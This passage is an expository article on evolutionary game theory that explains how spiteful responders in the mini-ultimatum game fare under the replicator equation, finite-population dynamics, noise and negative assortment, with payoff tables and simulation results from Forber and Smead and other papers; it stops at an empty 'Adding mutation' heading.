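# Spite in the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game: When Spiteful Responders Take Over

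## The ultimatum game, the spiteful strategy and two ways to model evolution

In the ultimatum game, two players divide a sum of money or some other resource. The proposer names a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share. Otherwise both get nothing, and there is no second offer. Economists have used the game since the early 1980s to study bargaining and fairness, and evolutionary theorists later used it to model contests in which one party moves first. Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, give the example of an animal that reaches a patch of territory first and defends either half of it or most of it. A latecomer can settle for the rest or mount a damaging challenge.

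A responder who cares only about the size of their own share should accept any positive offer. Güth and Kocher (2013) formalise this argument in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. The proposer divides a sum p into x for themselves and y for the responder. The responder then picks δ, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and the two payoffs are δx and δy. Whenever y is above zero, acceptance pays y and rejection pays nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount and keeps the rest. Game theorists call this outcome subgame perfect because every choice is the best one available at that point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

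The game has many other equilibria in the looser sense of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing plans alone. If the responder plans to refuse anything under half, the proposer does best to offer half, and the responder never has to refuse. Any split can be an equilibrium in this way, supported by a threat that a payoff-maximising responder would not carry out if the proposer offered less.

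Real responders often do reject low offers. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first experiment, reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. According to Güth and Kocher, people have since turned them down so regularly that proposers earn most by offering 40 or 50 per cent. Researchers use evolutionary models to study how a population could come to contain players who reject offers at their own expense. These models go back at least to *Learning to be imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995), which found that noisy learning readily leads to equilibria that are not subgame perfect.

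### Four strategies and their payoffs

A complete strategy for the ultimatum game consists of an offer and a lowest acceptable offer, and each can lie anywhere between nothing and the whole sum. To make the mathematics manageable, most evolutionary work uses the mini-ultimatum game, which has only two offers and two responses. The sum is 1. A fair proposer offers half. An unfair proposer keeps a share d, somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and leaves 1 − d; d is the unfair demand. Every responder accepts a fair offer, so responders differ only in how they treat an unfair one. Four strategies remain:

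| Strategy | Offer as proposer | Response to an unfair offer |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | unfair | accept |
| Spiteful | unfair | reject |
| Lenient | fair | accept |
| Fair | fair | reject |

The names of the four strategies vary from paper to paper. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, call them unfair, spite, altruistic and fair, in the order of the table. *Deterministic theory of evolutionary games on temporal networks* uses reasonable, immoral, generous and fair.

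When two individuals meet, each proposes once and responds once, and each adds up the two results. Forber and Smead give the payoffs in general form. Each entry below is what the player in the row earns against the player in the column:

| | Selfish | Spiteful | Lenient | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 1 − d | d + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spiteful | d | 0 | d + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lenient | 1.5 − d | 1.5 − d | 1 | 1 |
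| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

For d = 0.9, the value that Forber and Smead use in their simulations, the table becomes:

| | Selfish | Spiteful | Lenient | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Spiteful | 0.9 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Lenient | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

When a spiteful player meets a selfish one, each proposes once. The spiteful player demands 0.9, and the selfish player accepts. The selfish player also demands 0.9, but the spiteful player refuses, so both get nothing from that half. The spiteful player's total is 0.9 and the selfish player's is 0.1, which is the entry in the selfish row and spiteful column of the payoff table. When a lenient player meets a spiteful one, the lenient player offers half and the spiteful player accepts, so each gets 0.5. The spiteful player then demands 0.9, and the lenient player accepts the remaining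 0.1. The totals are 0.6 for the lenient player and 1.4 for the spiteful one.

The selfish and spiteful rows are identical against lenient and fair opponents, who never make an unfair offer. Against the other two opponents, the spiteful player earns 0.1 less because they reject an offer of that size. The selfish strategy therefore weakly dominates the spiteful one, meaning it never does worse and sometimes does better. The lenient strategy dominates the fair one in the same way. Yet when a spiteful player meets a selfish player, the spiteful player earns 0.9 and the selfish player 0.1. By rejecting a low offer, a spiteful player earns less than they could have but does better relative to their opponent. How the population is put together determines which of these two comparisons decides who leaves more offspring, and this accounts for most of the disagreement between models of spite.

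### What makes a rejection spiteful

In *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model* (1970), the biologist William Hamilton introduced the idea of evolutionary spite by asking whether an animal would ever be ready "to harm itself in order to harm another more". A responder who rejects an unfair offer does this, because the responder gives up 1 − d while the proposer loses d, which is larger than 0.5. At d = 0.9, the proposer loses nine times as much as the responder. If the responder rejected an even split, both would lose the same amount.

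Many harmful acts fail Hamilton's test because the actor gains from them. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, sort social acts by their effect on the reproduction of both parties. An act that benefits the actor and harms the other is selfish, and an act is spiteful only if it harms the other without directly benefiting the actor. Foster and colleagues class gulls' killing of their neighbours' chicks as selfish, even when the gulls don't eat them, because the gulls probably benefit from having fewer competitors. Rejection in the one-shot ultimatum game passes the test because the two players never meet again and nobody else is watching. It may not pass in repeated play, where, as Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) note in *Stochastic ultimatum game*, a responder who expects to face the same proposer again can refuse now in the hope of a better offer later. A refusal that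 brings better offers is closer to an investment than to spite. Hamilton proposed that spite could spread when it harms individuals less likely than average to share the actor's genes, a condition that arises to some degree simply because a group is small.

Only the responder's half of the spiteful strategy is costly in this sense. An unfair offer earns d if the other side accepts it, so it is selfish under the classification of Foster and colleagues. Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty nevertheless treat the combination of a low offer and a high demand as the mark of spite, since it makes agreement unlikely and so lowers both sides' payoffs. Forber and Smead have a better argument for the label. They observe that a spiteful player holds every opponent's payoff to the lowest level that any of the four strategies can. The table for d = 0.9 confirms this, since the smallest number in every row is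 in the spiteful column, sometimes tied with another.

The fair strategy includes the same rejection, in which the responder gives up the same amount and does the same harm, so by Hamilton's wording alone it would count as spite too. Most authors read it as punishment. Fair players make the offer that they demand from others, and where most people offer half, they reject only those who don't. Their rejections also make unfair offers unprofitable: a selfish player earns 0.5 against a fair one, while two fair players earn 1 each. Spiteful players reject the same offer that they make, so they can't be upholding a rule. Forber and Smead add that in a population of spiteful and lenient players, nobody has reason to expect a fair offer, so rejections there cannot be a response to a broken expectation. They also acknowledge a dispute over whether even the fair player's punishment is altruistic or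 spiteful. A single rejection does not show which kind of player made it, and Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, found both kinds among human responders.

### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory does not assume that players reason. Each individual has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, explain that this can be interpreted genetically, with high-payoff individuals having more offspring, or culturally, with other people copying them. The mathematics is much the same for both.

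The oldest model supposes an infinitely large population, in which luck averages out completely. Its rule is the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x (F − F̄)

Here x is the share of the population that uses some strategy, F is the average payoff of its users, and F̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy that earns more than the average grows in proportion to the difference. When players are paired at random, F is the average of the strategy's row in the payoff table, weighted by how common each opposing strategy is.

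Suppose that 90 per cent of a population are lenient and 10 per cent spiteful, with d = 0.9. A spiteful player earns 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.26 on average, and a lenient player earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The population average is 0.99, so the spiteful share initially grows at a rate of 0.1 × (1.26 − 0.99) = 0.027. It grows because spiteful players make unfair offers to people who accept them. Rejecting unfair offers lowers their average payoff by 0.01, since a lone selfish player in the same population would earn 1.27.

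The same small loss occurs in general, because with random pairing a rejection harms selfish and spiteful proposers at the same rate, while only the responder who rejects bears the cost. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) quotes a summary in which Morgan and Steglitz (2003) conclude that the standard replicator equation rules out spite in Hamilton's sense. They proposed a variant in which a strategy grows according to the difference between its own payoff and its opponent's in each meeting. Under that rule, a spiteful player's 0.9 against a selfish player's 0.1 counts as a gain of 0.8. The variant shows how much the result depends on the way success is measured, but it assumes that harming a neighbour is an advantage, which a model meant to explain spite should preferably derive.

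Equilibrium in these models means resistance to rare mutants. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) does strictly better than any rare mutant once it is common. Strategy S is an ESS if, for every other strategy M, either S earns more against S than M does, or the two earn the same against S and S earns more against M than M earns against itself. A weak ESS may tie with M in both comparisons.

We can apply the definition by reading down a column of the payoff table. In a population of selfish players, a selfish player earns 1 and mutants earn 0.9, 0.6 or 0.5, so selfishness is an ESS. In a population of fair players, residents earn 1 and selfish and spiteful mutants earn 0.5, but a lenient mutant also earns 1, because lenient and fair players behave identically when nobody makes an unfair offer. Fairness is therefore only a weak ESS. Lenient players can accumulate by chance, and Forber and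 Smead note that such drift may carry the population to a point where selfish players can invade. In a population of spiteful players with random pairing, everyone earns 0 and any of the other three strategies would earn more, so the population is highly unstable.

### Finite populations, where chance counts

Real populations have some finite size N, and in them an individual with a high payoff can still die childless. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, put game payoffs into the Moran process, an older model from population genetics. At each step one individual reproduces, with a chance that rises with its payoff, and its offspring has the same strategy. One random individual dies and the offspring takes its place, so N stays constant. In the version that Traulsen and Hauert review, a player's fitness, meaning its weight in the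 draw for reproduction, is

f = 1 − w + wπ

where π is the player's average payoff and w, between 0 and 1, is the selection strength. At w = 0 payoffs make no difference and only chance decides. At w = 1 fitness equals payoff.

Without mutation the process always ends with one strategy in sole possession. The central quantity is therefore the fixation probability: the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over the whole population. Let g(j) be the chance that the number of mutants falls from j to j − 1 in one step, divided by the chance that it rises to j + 1. Then the fixation probability is

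ρ = 1 / (1 + g(1) + g(1)g(2) + … + g(1)g(2)···g(N−1))

If a mutant has no advantage or disadvantage, every g(j) is 1 and ρ is 1/N. Researchers use this neutral value as the benchmark, and selection favors a mutant whose ρ is larger.

The smallest possible population has one spiteful and one selfish player. With d = 0.9 and w = 1, the spiteful player earns 0.9 and the selfish player 0.1, so the spiteful player reproduces with probability 0.9. Then one of the two original players dies at random. In 45 per cent of steps the result is two spiteful players, in 5 per cent it is two selfish players, and in the remaining half nothing changes. The spiteful type eventually takes over with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 under neutral selection. With weaker selection, at w = 0.1, the probability falls to 0.52. Taylor and colleagues note that the advantage of harming an opponent is greatest in a population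 of two and declines as N grows. In an infinite population the result is reversed, because the selfish player's extra 0.1 decides the outcome.

Many finite models replace birth and death with imitation. In pairwise imitation two random individuals compare payoffs, and the first copies the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−w × lead))

where the lead is the second individual's payoff minus the first's. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, adopted this formula from statistical physics. Selection strength w can now be any positive number. When a selfish player with 0.1 looks at a spiteful player with 0.9, the chance of copying is 0.69 at w = 1 and above 0.999 at w = 10. Copying can also go the wrong way: at w = 1 the spiteful player would imitate the poorer selfish player with probability 0.31.

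Traulsen and Hauert show that as N grows and everything else stays fixed, random fluctuations shrink towards zero and the finite model approaches the replicator equation. For a given N, the product Nw is a good guide to how much randomness matters. When Nw is far below 1, the outcome is close to purely random, and when it is far above 1, a rare strategy at a disadvantage has almost no chance of fixation, as in the infinite model. However large it is, a finite population without mutation must eventually lose one of two strategies that would coexist permanently under the replicator equation, though Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time this takes grows exponentially with N.

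Mutation changes this, because a strategy that dies out can return. In Forber and Smead's version, a newborn takes a random strategy with probability m, and each of the four is equally likely. With m = 0.001, mutation produces a spiteful player in one of every 4,000 births on average. Such a population never settles permanently, so the natural measure of success is a strategy's average share of the population over a very long time.

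### Four ways to take over

The claim that spiteful players "take over" can mean several things, and authors do not always carefully distinguish them. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, for instance, call spite dominant when its frequency in the population jumps upward, although the selfish strategy dominates it in the game-theoretic sense.

Spite invades if its share rises from close to zero. In the replicator equation, this happens when a few spiteful players earn more than the population average. For a finite population, Taylor and colleagues ask whether a single mutant has higher fitness than the residents. Spite persists in a mixture if the population settles with both spiteful and other players, or, in a finite population, if spite lasts for a long time or keeps a substantial average share under mutation. It becomes the majority if more than half of all players are spiteful. It can be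 the most common strategy without being the majority, since with four strategies a share of 30 per cent can be enough. Spite replaces everyone if all other strategies disappear, which in a finite population is called fixation.

None of the four outcomes guarantees the next. Spite invades a lenient population, as the earlier calculation showed, assuming for now that these are the only two types. The spiteful players' payoff is 1.4 times the share of lenient players, so it drops as spite spreads and spiteful players increasingly meet and refuse one another. When the spiteful share reaches 0.4, both types earn 0.84 and the shares stop changing. Spite has invaded and persists, but it is neither the majority nor the only strategy left.

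When chance affects evolution, selection can favour one strategy replacing another even though it opposes the first mutant. Taylor and colleagues analyse a game with two strategies, A and B, in which A earns 2.9 against A and 1.8 against B, while B earns 2.2 against A and 2 against B. In populations of 10 to 76 individuals, a single A player is less fit than the B players around it. Its chance of fixation is still above 1/N, because A players become fitter than B players once chance has produced a few more of them.

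The mixture of 40 per cent spiteful and 60 per cent lenient players also depends on the absence of the other two strategies. With random pairing, a single selfish player who enters the population earns 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.88, more than the 0.84 everyone else earns, so the selfish share begins to grow.

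## Run the replicator equation with random pairing

The payoff table is enough to prove that, under random pairing, spiteful players decline relative to selfish ones in every population that contains both, and eventually disappear. One example is the mixture of spiteful and lenient players once a selfish newcomer invades it.

### Why spiteful players lose to selfish ones

Let s, p, l and f be the shares of selfish, spiteful, lenient and fair players. Weighting the first two rows of the table by these shares gives the average payoffs:

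selfish: s + (1 − d)p + (d + 0.5)l + 0.5f

spiteful: ds + (d + 0.5)l + 0.5f

The terms for lenient and fair opponents are the same in both lines, so they cancel in the subtraction:

selfish − spiteful = (1 − d)(s + p)

A spiteful player gives up 1 − d by refusing an unfair offer, and meets someone who makes one with probability s + p. In the replicator equation, each strategy's proportional growth rate is its payoff minus the population average, so the average cancels when we compare two strategies. The ratio of spiteful to selfish players therefore always shrinks at the proportional rate (1 − d)(s + p). At d = 0.9, the ratio halves about every 7 units of time if nearly everyone makes unfair offers, and about every 700 if only one player in a hundred does.

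Spiteful players can increase their share of the population for a while even when their ratio to selfish players is falling and they will eventually die out. If the earlier population is still 90 per cent lenient but half of the rest are selfish instead of spiteful, the selfish earn 1.315, the spiteful 1.305 and the lenient 0.96. Both kinds of unfair proposer then spread at the expense of the lenient players, the selfish slightly faster.

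The ratio also stops shrinking if unfair offers vanish, so it can level off above zero while selfish and spiteful players are both dying out. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, overlook this case when they state that the ratio goes to zero, but their conclusion still holds. The ratio does go to zero if unfair offers persist, and if they vanish, the spiteful players must have vanished too, because they make unfair offers themselves.

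Fair players have the same disadvantage. They differ from lenient players only in refusing unfair offers, and lenient players earn more by the same amount, (1 − d)(s + p). Fair players can still survive, because a population of only fair and lenient players contains no unfair offers, so their willingness to refuse doesn't lower their payoff. Spiteful players don't have this protection, because they make unfair offers themselves and so any population that includes them has unfair offers to refuse.

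### Where the population ends

Each player earns income as both a proposer and a responder. As a proposer at d = 0.9, an unfair player earns 0.9 times the share of players who would accept an unfair offer, and a fair or lenient player earns 0.5. Unfair offers earn more once over 5/9 of the population, about 56 per cent, would accept them. As a responder, a player who accepts unfair offers earns an extra 0.1 times the share of unfair proposers.

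Unfair offers decline while most responders refuse them, but willingness to accept them tends to grow as long as anyone makes them. If unfair offers die out before acceptance passes 5/9, the population ends as a mixture of lenient and fair players. Otherwise, unfair offers spread again and everyone ends up selfish.

Suppose the population starts with a quarter of each type. Half the players would accept an unfair offer, so unfair proposers earn 0.45 from their offers, while fair proposers earn 0.5. Fair offers spread at first, but solving the replicator equation shows that they reach only 53 per cent before the share of players who would accept an unfair offer passes 5/9. From then on the population moves towards the all-selfish state. The spiteful share falls from 25 to 21 per cent by the turning point, stays just under 20 per cent while unfair offers recover, and then falls towards zero.

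Fair offers win only if the starting population is quite lopsided. Suppose that willingness to accept an unfair offer is equally common among fair and unfair proposers. If half of all players would accept one, about 95 per cent of players must make fair offers at the start. If only 40 per cent would accept, 64 per cent is enough.

To estimate how often each ending occurs, Forber and Smead drew 10,000 starting populations at random, with every possible mix of the four strategies equally likely, and set d at 0.9. They then ran a discrete-step version of the replicator equation, which multiplies each strategy's share by its payoff and divides by the population's average payoff, until the shares stopped changing. Of the runs, 71.46 per cent ended with only selfish players and the other 28.54 per cent ended with a mixture of lenient and fair players. No run ended with spiteful players in the population.

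### Why the lenient–fair mixture does not last

Lenient and fair players earn the same when nobody makes an unfair offer, so if chance moves their mixture from 30 to 35 per cent lenient, selection does not bring it back. Game theorists call such a state neutrally stable. The mixture resists unfair proposers only while the lenient share is at most 5/9, because a rare unfair mutant earns 0.5 as a responder and 0.9 times the lenient share as a proposer.

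In a finite population, chance can carry the mixture past that point. Nowak and colleagues explain that repeated mutation can do the same in an infinite population, because lenient players increase relative to fair ones whenever any unfair proposer is present. If 1 per cent of selfish players enter a population of 70 per cent fair and 30 per cent lenient players, the newcomers earn about 0.77 and die out. Before they do, the fair players lose payoff by rejecting their offers, and the lenient share ends up roughly a tenth of a percentage point higher. More failed invasions raise it further until an invasion succeeds.

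The first successful invader could be spiteful, because a rare spiteful mutant earns the same as a rare selfish one. Both almost never meet an unfair offer. If no selfish player appears, the population moves to a mixture of 40 per cent spiteful and 60 per cent lenient players, and the fair strategy is lost. Nowak and colleagues write that both missing strategies, fair and selfish, can invade this mixture. But under their payoffs, a fair newcomer earns less than the residents, 0.80 against 0.84 in the running example. Only a selfish newcomer earns more, and its invasion leads to the all-selfish state.

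When Forber and Smead repeated their simulations with a mutation rate of 0.001, every run with random pairing ended close to the all-selfish state. About one offer in a thousand was fair, and only because of mutation. The 28.54 per cent of runs that ended in fair offers in the earlier simulations did so only because those simulations left out mutation.

### Noise that keeps rejecters alive

Gale and colleagues found conditions under which mutation works against the selfish outcome, in a model with a different basic design from the one above. They put proposers and responders in two separate, infinitely large populations, so nobody plays both roles. The sum to be divided is 40 units. A proposer's strategy is an offer from 1 to 40, a responder's is the lowest offer they would accept, and a replicator equation governs each population.

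With every strategy equally common at the start and no noise, proposers converged on an offer of 9, a little over 20 per cent. Low offers had disappeared before selection could remove the responders who would refuse them. Gale and colleagues did not trust this result by itself, because strategies that die out in the replicator equation can never come back to test the others. They therefore added noise. At every moment a small fraction of players misread the game and adopt a strategy at random. The table gives the offer that almost all proposers ended up making, for different noise levels in the two populations:

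| Noise among proposers | Responder noise 0.1 | Responder noise 0.01 | Responder noise 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Offers fall to the minimum of 1 when proposers are much noisier than responders, and they stay near 20 per cent when responders are the noisier side. Proposers' mistakes produce low offers, and responders who refuse those offers earn less than responders who accept them. Responders' mistakes keep adding responders who refuse low offers to the population. If there are enough of them, proposers do better by not making low offers.

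Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier than proposers, because a responder facing a tiny offer loses little by making a mistake and so has little reason to be careful. They therefore let each side's noise fall as the gap between its best and worst payoffs widens. The offer was 9 for all sixteen combinations of the two constants in that formula. But it did depend on where the population started. For example, if all responders began by accepting 3 or more, offers settled at 3.

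A version of the game with only two offers has an exact solution. The fair offer gives each side 2, and the unfair one gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1, which corresponds to d = 0.75. Noise pulls responders towards an even split between accepting and refusing, and against such a split an unfair offer earns only 1.5 on average. A stable state with fair offers and many rejecters exists if responders are more than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as noisy as proposers. Between 50 and 59 per cent of responders would then accept an unfair offer. At d = 0.9, responders must be about 18 times as noisy as proposers. A responder gives up less by refusing at d = 0.9, but a proposer gains so much from an accepted unfair offer that unfair offers earn more than fair ones once over 56 per cent of responders accept them.

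In the full game, the noise can be less lopsided, since equal noise already supports an offer of 7. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* traces the stability of each offer to a two-offer game within the full one. Lower offers are easier to stabilise partly because proposers stand to lose more by departing from them.

None of these surviving rejecters is spiteful in the sense of the four-strategy table, because in a model with separate populations no individual both makes and refuses unfair offers. They survive because proposers have learned to avoid unfair offers, so rejecters refuse almost nothing and lose almost no payoff by being willing to refuse. They don't profit from the harm they could do. Among the four strategies, they most resemble the fair player in a lenient–fair mixture. Gale and colleagues also expect the selfish outcome to win in what they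 call the ultralong run, when rare shocks can push a population from one stable state to another.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rebuilt the model and argue that its results depend too heavily on the noise. A player who picks a strategy at random demands half the sum on average, so when selection has pushed demands close to zero, almost every mistake raises them. Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced these random draws with small steps up or down from a player's current strategy. They needed much higher mutation rates to get comparable offers and demands, 0.75 in their illustration compared with 0.15 with random draws. They also write that without any mutation almost all starting populations end at the lowest offers and demands, which does not fit the noise-free run that stopped at 9. Their objection to the noise still stands, so the size of the surviving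 offers is weak evidence. Gale and colleagues asked readers not to remember their results for the figure of 20 per cent.

### Offers and demands of any size

With only two possible offers, a population cannot become more selfish in small steps. Nowak and colleagues therefore also let a player's offer and lowest acceptable offer take any value between 0 and 1. In their simulations, 100 players reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and offspring copied both values with a random error of at most 0.005. Both values fell close to zero.

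*A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game* (Page and Nowak, 2001) explains how this happens. If typical offers are above typical demands, a player who offers slightly less keeps more and still gets every deal, so offers fall until they approach the demands. Some offers then fail, because players vary a little around the average. Players with lower demands miss fewer deals, so demands fall, and players with slightly higher offers do better too. Once offers are again safely above demands, they resume their fall, and each cycle lowers the demands further. Neither offers nor demands quite reach zero in the simulations, because mutation keeps producing a few players with higher demands, and a proposer loses far more from a failed deal than from a slightly better offer.

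Players who offer less than they would accept are the counterpart of spiteful players here. If everyone in a population offers far less than they would accept, every offer is rejected and everyone earns nothing. Unlike in the all-spiteful population of the two-offer game, a mutant does no better, because mutations are small and its offers are rejected too. Selection then has no effect, and the population drifts until some offers meet some demands. After that, offers and demands fall as before.

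The outcome changes if some proposers know which offers a responder has accepted before. Nowak and colleagues gave a fraction of players this information, and those proposers offered no more than they had to. Accepting a low offer therefore led to worse offers later. When enough players were informed, offers and demands rose close to half.

### Leaving out spite and misreading the simulations

Forber and Smead observe that evolutionary studies of the ultimatum game often ignore spite because selection removes it in the baseline model. Nowak and colleagues, for example, leave it out of their main text on the grounds that it "gets eliminated anyway", though they analyse all four strategies in their notes. Leaving spite out does not change which outcomes are possible under random pairing, but weak dominance is a poor reason for doing so. The lenient strategy also weakly dominates the fair one,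 yet the fair strategy survived in more than a quarter of Forber and Smead's runs. Deleting every weakly dominated strategy would leave only selfish and lenient players, and selfish players would always win.

The shortcut also fails when an assumption changes. In the two-offer version of the reputation model, fair proposers reduce their average offer by an amount a to anyone who accepts unfair offers. Spiteful players refuse such offers, so they avoid the reduction and earn more than selfish players whenever a times the share of fair proposers exceeds (1 − d) times the share of unfair proposers. With a = 0.1 and d = 0.9, this happens once fair proposers are the majority. Nowak and colleagues found that the population still ends up all selfish or all fair, but they needed the four-strategy analysis to show it. Spite can do still better when players meet unlike types more often than by chance.

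Leaving out strategies can reverse the result. Page and Nowak reran their continuous model with players who had to offer exactly what they demanded, which excludes both spiteful and lenient behaviour. Offers then converged on about half instead of zero, because players could no longer lower their offers and demands separately.

Percentages such as 71 and 29 measure the sizes of basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which a population reaches each ending. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* describes how evolutionary game theorists commonly treat an ending as significant if many starting points lead to it. Forber and Smead go further and call the selfish outcome "the most likely result". That is true if all starting mixtures are equally likely in nature, as they were in their program, but nobody has shown this. If real populations began close to equal shares of the four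 strategies, nearly all of them would become selfish. If they began with customs from other kinds of bargaining, fair offers might prevail more often. Gale and colleagues argue in this way when they propose that people enter ultimatum experiments with habits from everyday bargaining, where responders have more power. The percentages are safer for comparing two versions of a model that draw their starting points in the same way.

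## Change who meets whom

Forber and Smead kept the payoff table, d = 0.9 and the way of drawing starting populations, and changed only the pairing, so that players met strategies other than their own more often than by chance. Biologists call this negative assortment. With enough of it, spiteful players stay in the population and often become the majority. Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, described this as the only evolutionary model of spite in the ultimatum game up to then, and in 2026 Patra and colleagues still listed negative assortment among the known routes to spite.

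### The pairing rule

In Forber and Smead's rule, a player meets someone with a different strategy with probability r−, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. When the partner has to be different, the chance of meeting each other strategy is proportional to its share. Writing r for r−, the average payoff of strategy i is

F(i) = (1 − r) Σ xⱼ π(i, j) + r Σ [xⱼ / (1 − xᵢ)] π(i, j)

xⱼ is the share of strategy j, and π(i, j) is what i earns against j in the payoff table. The first sum covers all strategies, and the second leaves out i. Dividing by 1 − xᵢ makes the chances of meeting the remaining strategies add up to 1. At r− = 0 the formula reduces to random pairing. The replicator equation stays the same.

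Players do not recognise each other's strategies, and a spiteful player refuses every unfair offer, whoever makes it. But spiteful players now meet each other less often than other players meet them, so their refusals hurt other strategies more than their own.

### When spite invades a selfish population

Consider a population of selfish players and a share q of spiteful ones. Everyone makes unfair offers. A selfish player earns d as proposer and 1 − d as responder, but loses the d if the partner is spiteful. A spiteful player never collects the 1 − d, and loses the d in the same circumstances. The average payoffs are therefore:

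selfish: 1 − d × (chance that the partner is spiteful)

spiteful: d − d × (chance that the partner is spiteful)

For a selfish player that chance is (1 − r)q + r, and for a spiteful player it is (1 − r)q. The difference between the two chances is r, so

spiteful − selfish = rd − (1 − d)

Spite increases relative to selfishness if r− is above (1 − d)/d, which is 1/9 at d = 0.9. A responder who refuses gives up 1 − d, and the proposer loses d. Forber and Smead present this condition as the counterpart of Hamilton's rule for altruism, which says that helping spreads if positive assortment exceeds the cost to the helper divided by the benefit to the recipient.

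Suppose r− is 0.2 and 1 per cent of the population is spiteful. Selfish players meet a spiteful partner 20.8 per cent of the time and earn 0.813 on average. Spiteful players meet one another 0.8 per cent of the time and earn 0.893. Their lead of 0.08 is the same whatever the value of q, so if these were the only two strategies, spite would eliminate selfishness. With random pairing, selfish players had a constant lead of 0.1.

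The threshold falls sharply as the proposer's share d in the unfair offer rises, from 2/3 at d = 0.6 to 1/3 at d = 0.75. Forber and Smead ran all their simulations at d = 0.9, where a refusal loses the responder little and the proposer a lot. For an even split, the formula gives a threshold of 1, so refusing a fair offer could never bring a relative advantage.

### The spiteful–lenient mixture

Lenient players can live alongside spiteful ones, because they offer half and spiteful players accept. Let p be the spiteful share of a population that contains only these two types. With a random partner, a spiteful player earns d − 0.5 − p more than a lenient one. With a partner of the other type, the spiteful player earns d + 0.5 and the lenient player 1.5 − d, a difference of 2d − 1. Weighting the two cases gives

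spiteful − lenient = (1 − r)(d − 0.5 − p) + r(2d − 1)

The two types earn the same when

p = (2d − 1)(1 + r) / (2(1 − r))

At d = 0.9 and r− = 0, the spiteful share is 40 per cent, as found earlier for random pairing. It rises to 49 per cent at r− = 0.10, 54 per cent at 0.15, 60 per cent at 0.20 and 74 per cent at 0.30. Lenient players lose from stronger assortment because they meet spiteful players more often and each other less often.

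Forber and Smead's formula gives a spiteful share of exactly one half when r− equals the invasion threshold (1 − d)/d, for any value of d, though they do not mention this. Spiteful players therefore make up the majority of the mixture under the same condition that lets them invade an all-selfish population.

The mixture can also be stable below that threshold. When meeting a spiteful partner, a rare selfish newcomer earns 1 − d more than a spiteful player does. But the newcomer meets spiteful players with probability p, while spiteful residents meet each other with probability only (1 − r)p. The residents therefore meet lenient partners, who are worth d + 0.5 to them, an extra rp of the time. Selfish newcomers fail if r(d + 0.5) is larger than 1 − d, which at d = 0.9 means r− above 1/14. At r− = 0.2, residents of both types earn 0.728, a selfish newcomer earns 0.62 and a fair one earns 0.70.

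Forber and Smead prove stability for moderate values of r− and for d between 5/8 and about 0.957. Above that upper limit, a fair newcomer can earn more than the residents. At d = 0.98, where a lenient player gets only 0.02 from accepting an unfair offer, this happens if r− is between about 0.05 and 0.29.

At d = 0.9 the mixture disappears when r− reaches 3/7, because the formula then puts the spiteful share at 100 per cent. Even so, fair players can invade an all-spiteful population, whose residents refuse each other's offers and earn nothing from them. A fair newcomer earns 0.5, since spiteful players accept half. The residents also earn 0.5 when they meet newcomers, but this happens in only a fraction r− of their meetings. The fair player's lead is therefore 0.5(1 − r−), and it stays the same as fair players become more common.

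### What the simulations found

Forber and Smead repeated their 10,000 runs for each value of r−, first without mutation. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached each ending, followed by the average share of fair offers across all runs.

| r− | All selfish | Lenient–fair mixture | Spiteful–lenient mixture | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.46 | 28.54 | 0 | 28.54 |
| 0.05 | 70.84 | 29.16 | 0 | 29.16 |
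| 0.10 | 58.79 | 27.32 | 13.89 | 34.45 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 27.19 | 72.81 | 60.60 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 26.11 | 73.89 | 55.67 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 26.05 | 73.95 | 50.70 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 24.27 | 75.73 | 43.74 |

At 0.05, the spiteful–lenient mixture is unstable and no run ends in it. At 0.10, which lies between the thresholds of 1/14 and 1/9, both the mixture and the all-selfish state are stable, and the starting population determines which one a run reaches. At 0.15 and above, no run ends all-selfish, and nearly three-quarters end with a spiteful majority.

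The share of fair offers jumps when the selfish ending disappears, then falls as spiteful players replace lenient ones in the mixture. Of the tested values, 0.15 gives the most fair offers, but the true peak is probably just above 1/9. At that point, half the players in the mixture are lenient, and if 73 per cent of runs still ended in it, about 64 per cent of all offers would be fair.

These fair offers come with many refusals, which lower the average payoff. In the mixture at r− = 0.15, responders refuse 46 per cent of unfair offers, or a quarter of all offers, and the average player earns 0.76, compared with 1 in an all-selfish population. At r− = 0.30, responders refuse nearly two-fifths of all offers and the average payoff is 0.67.

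### Adding mutation

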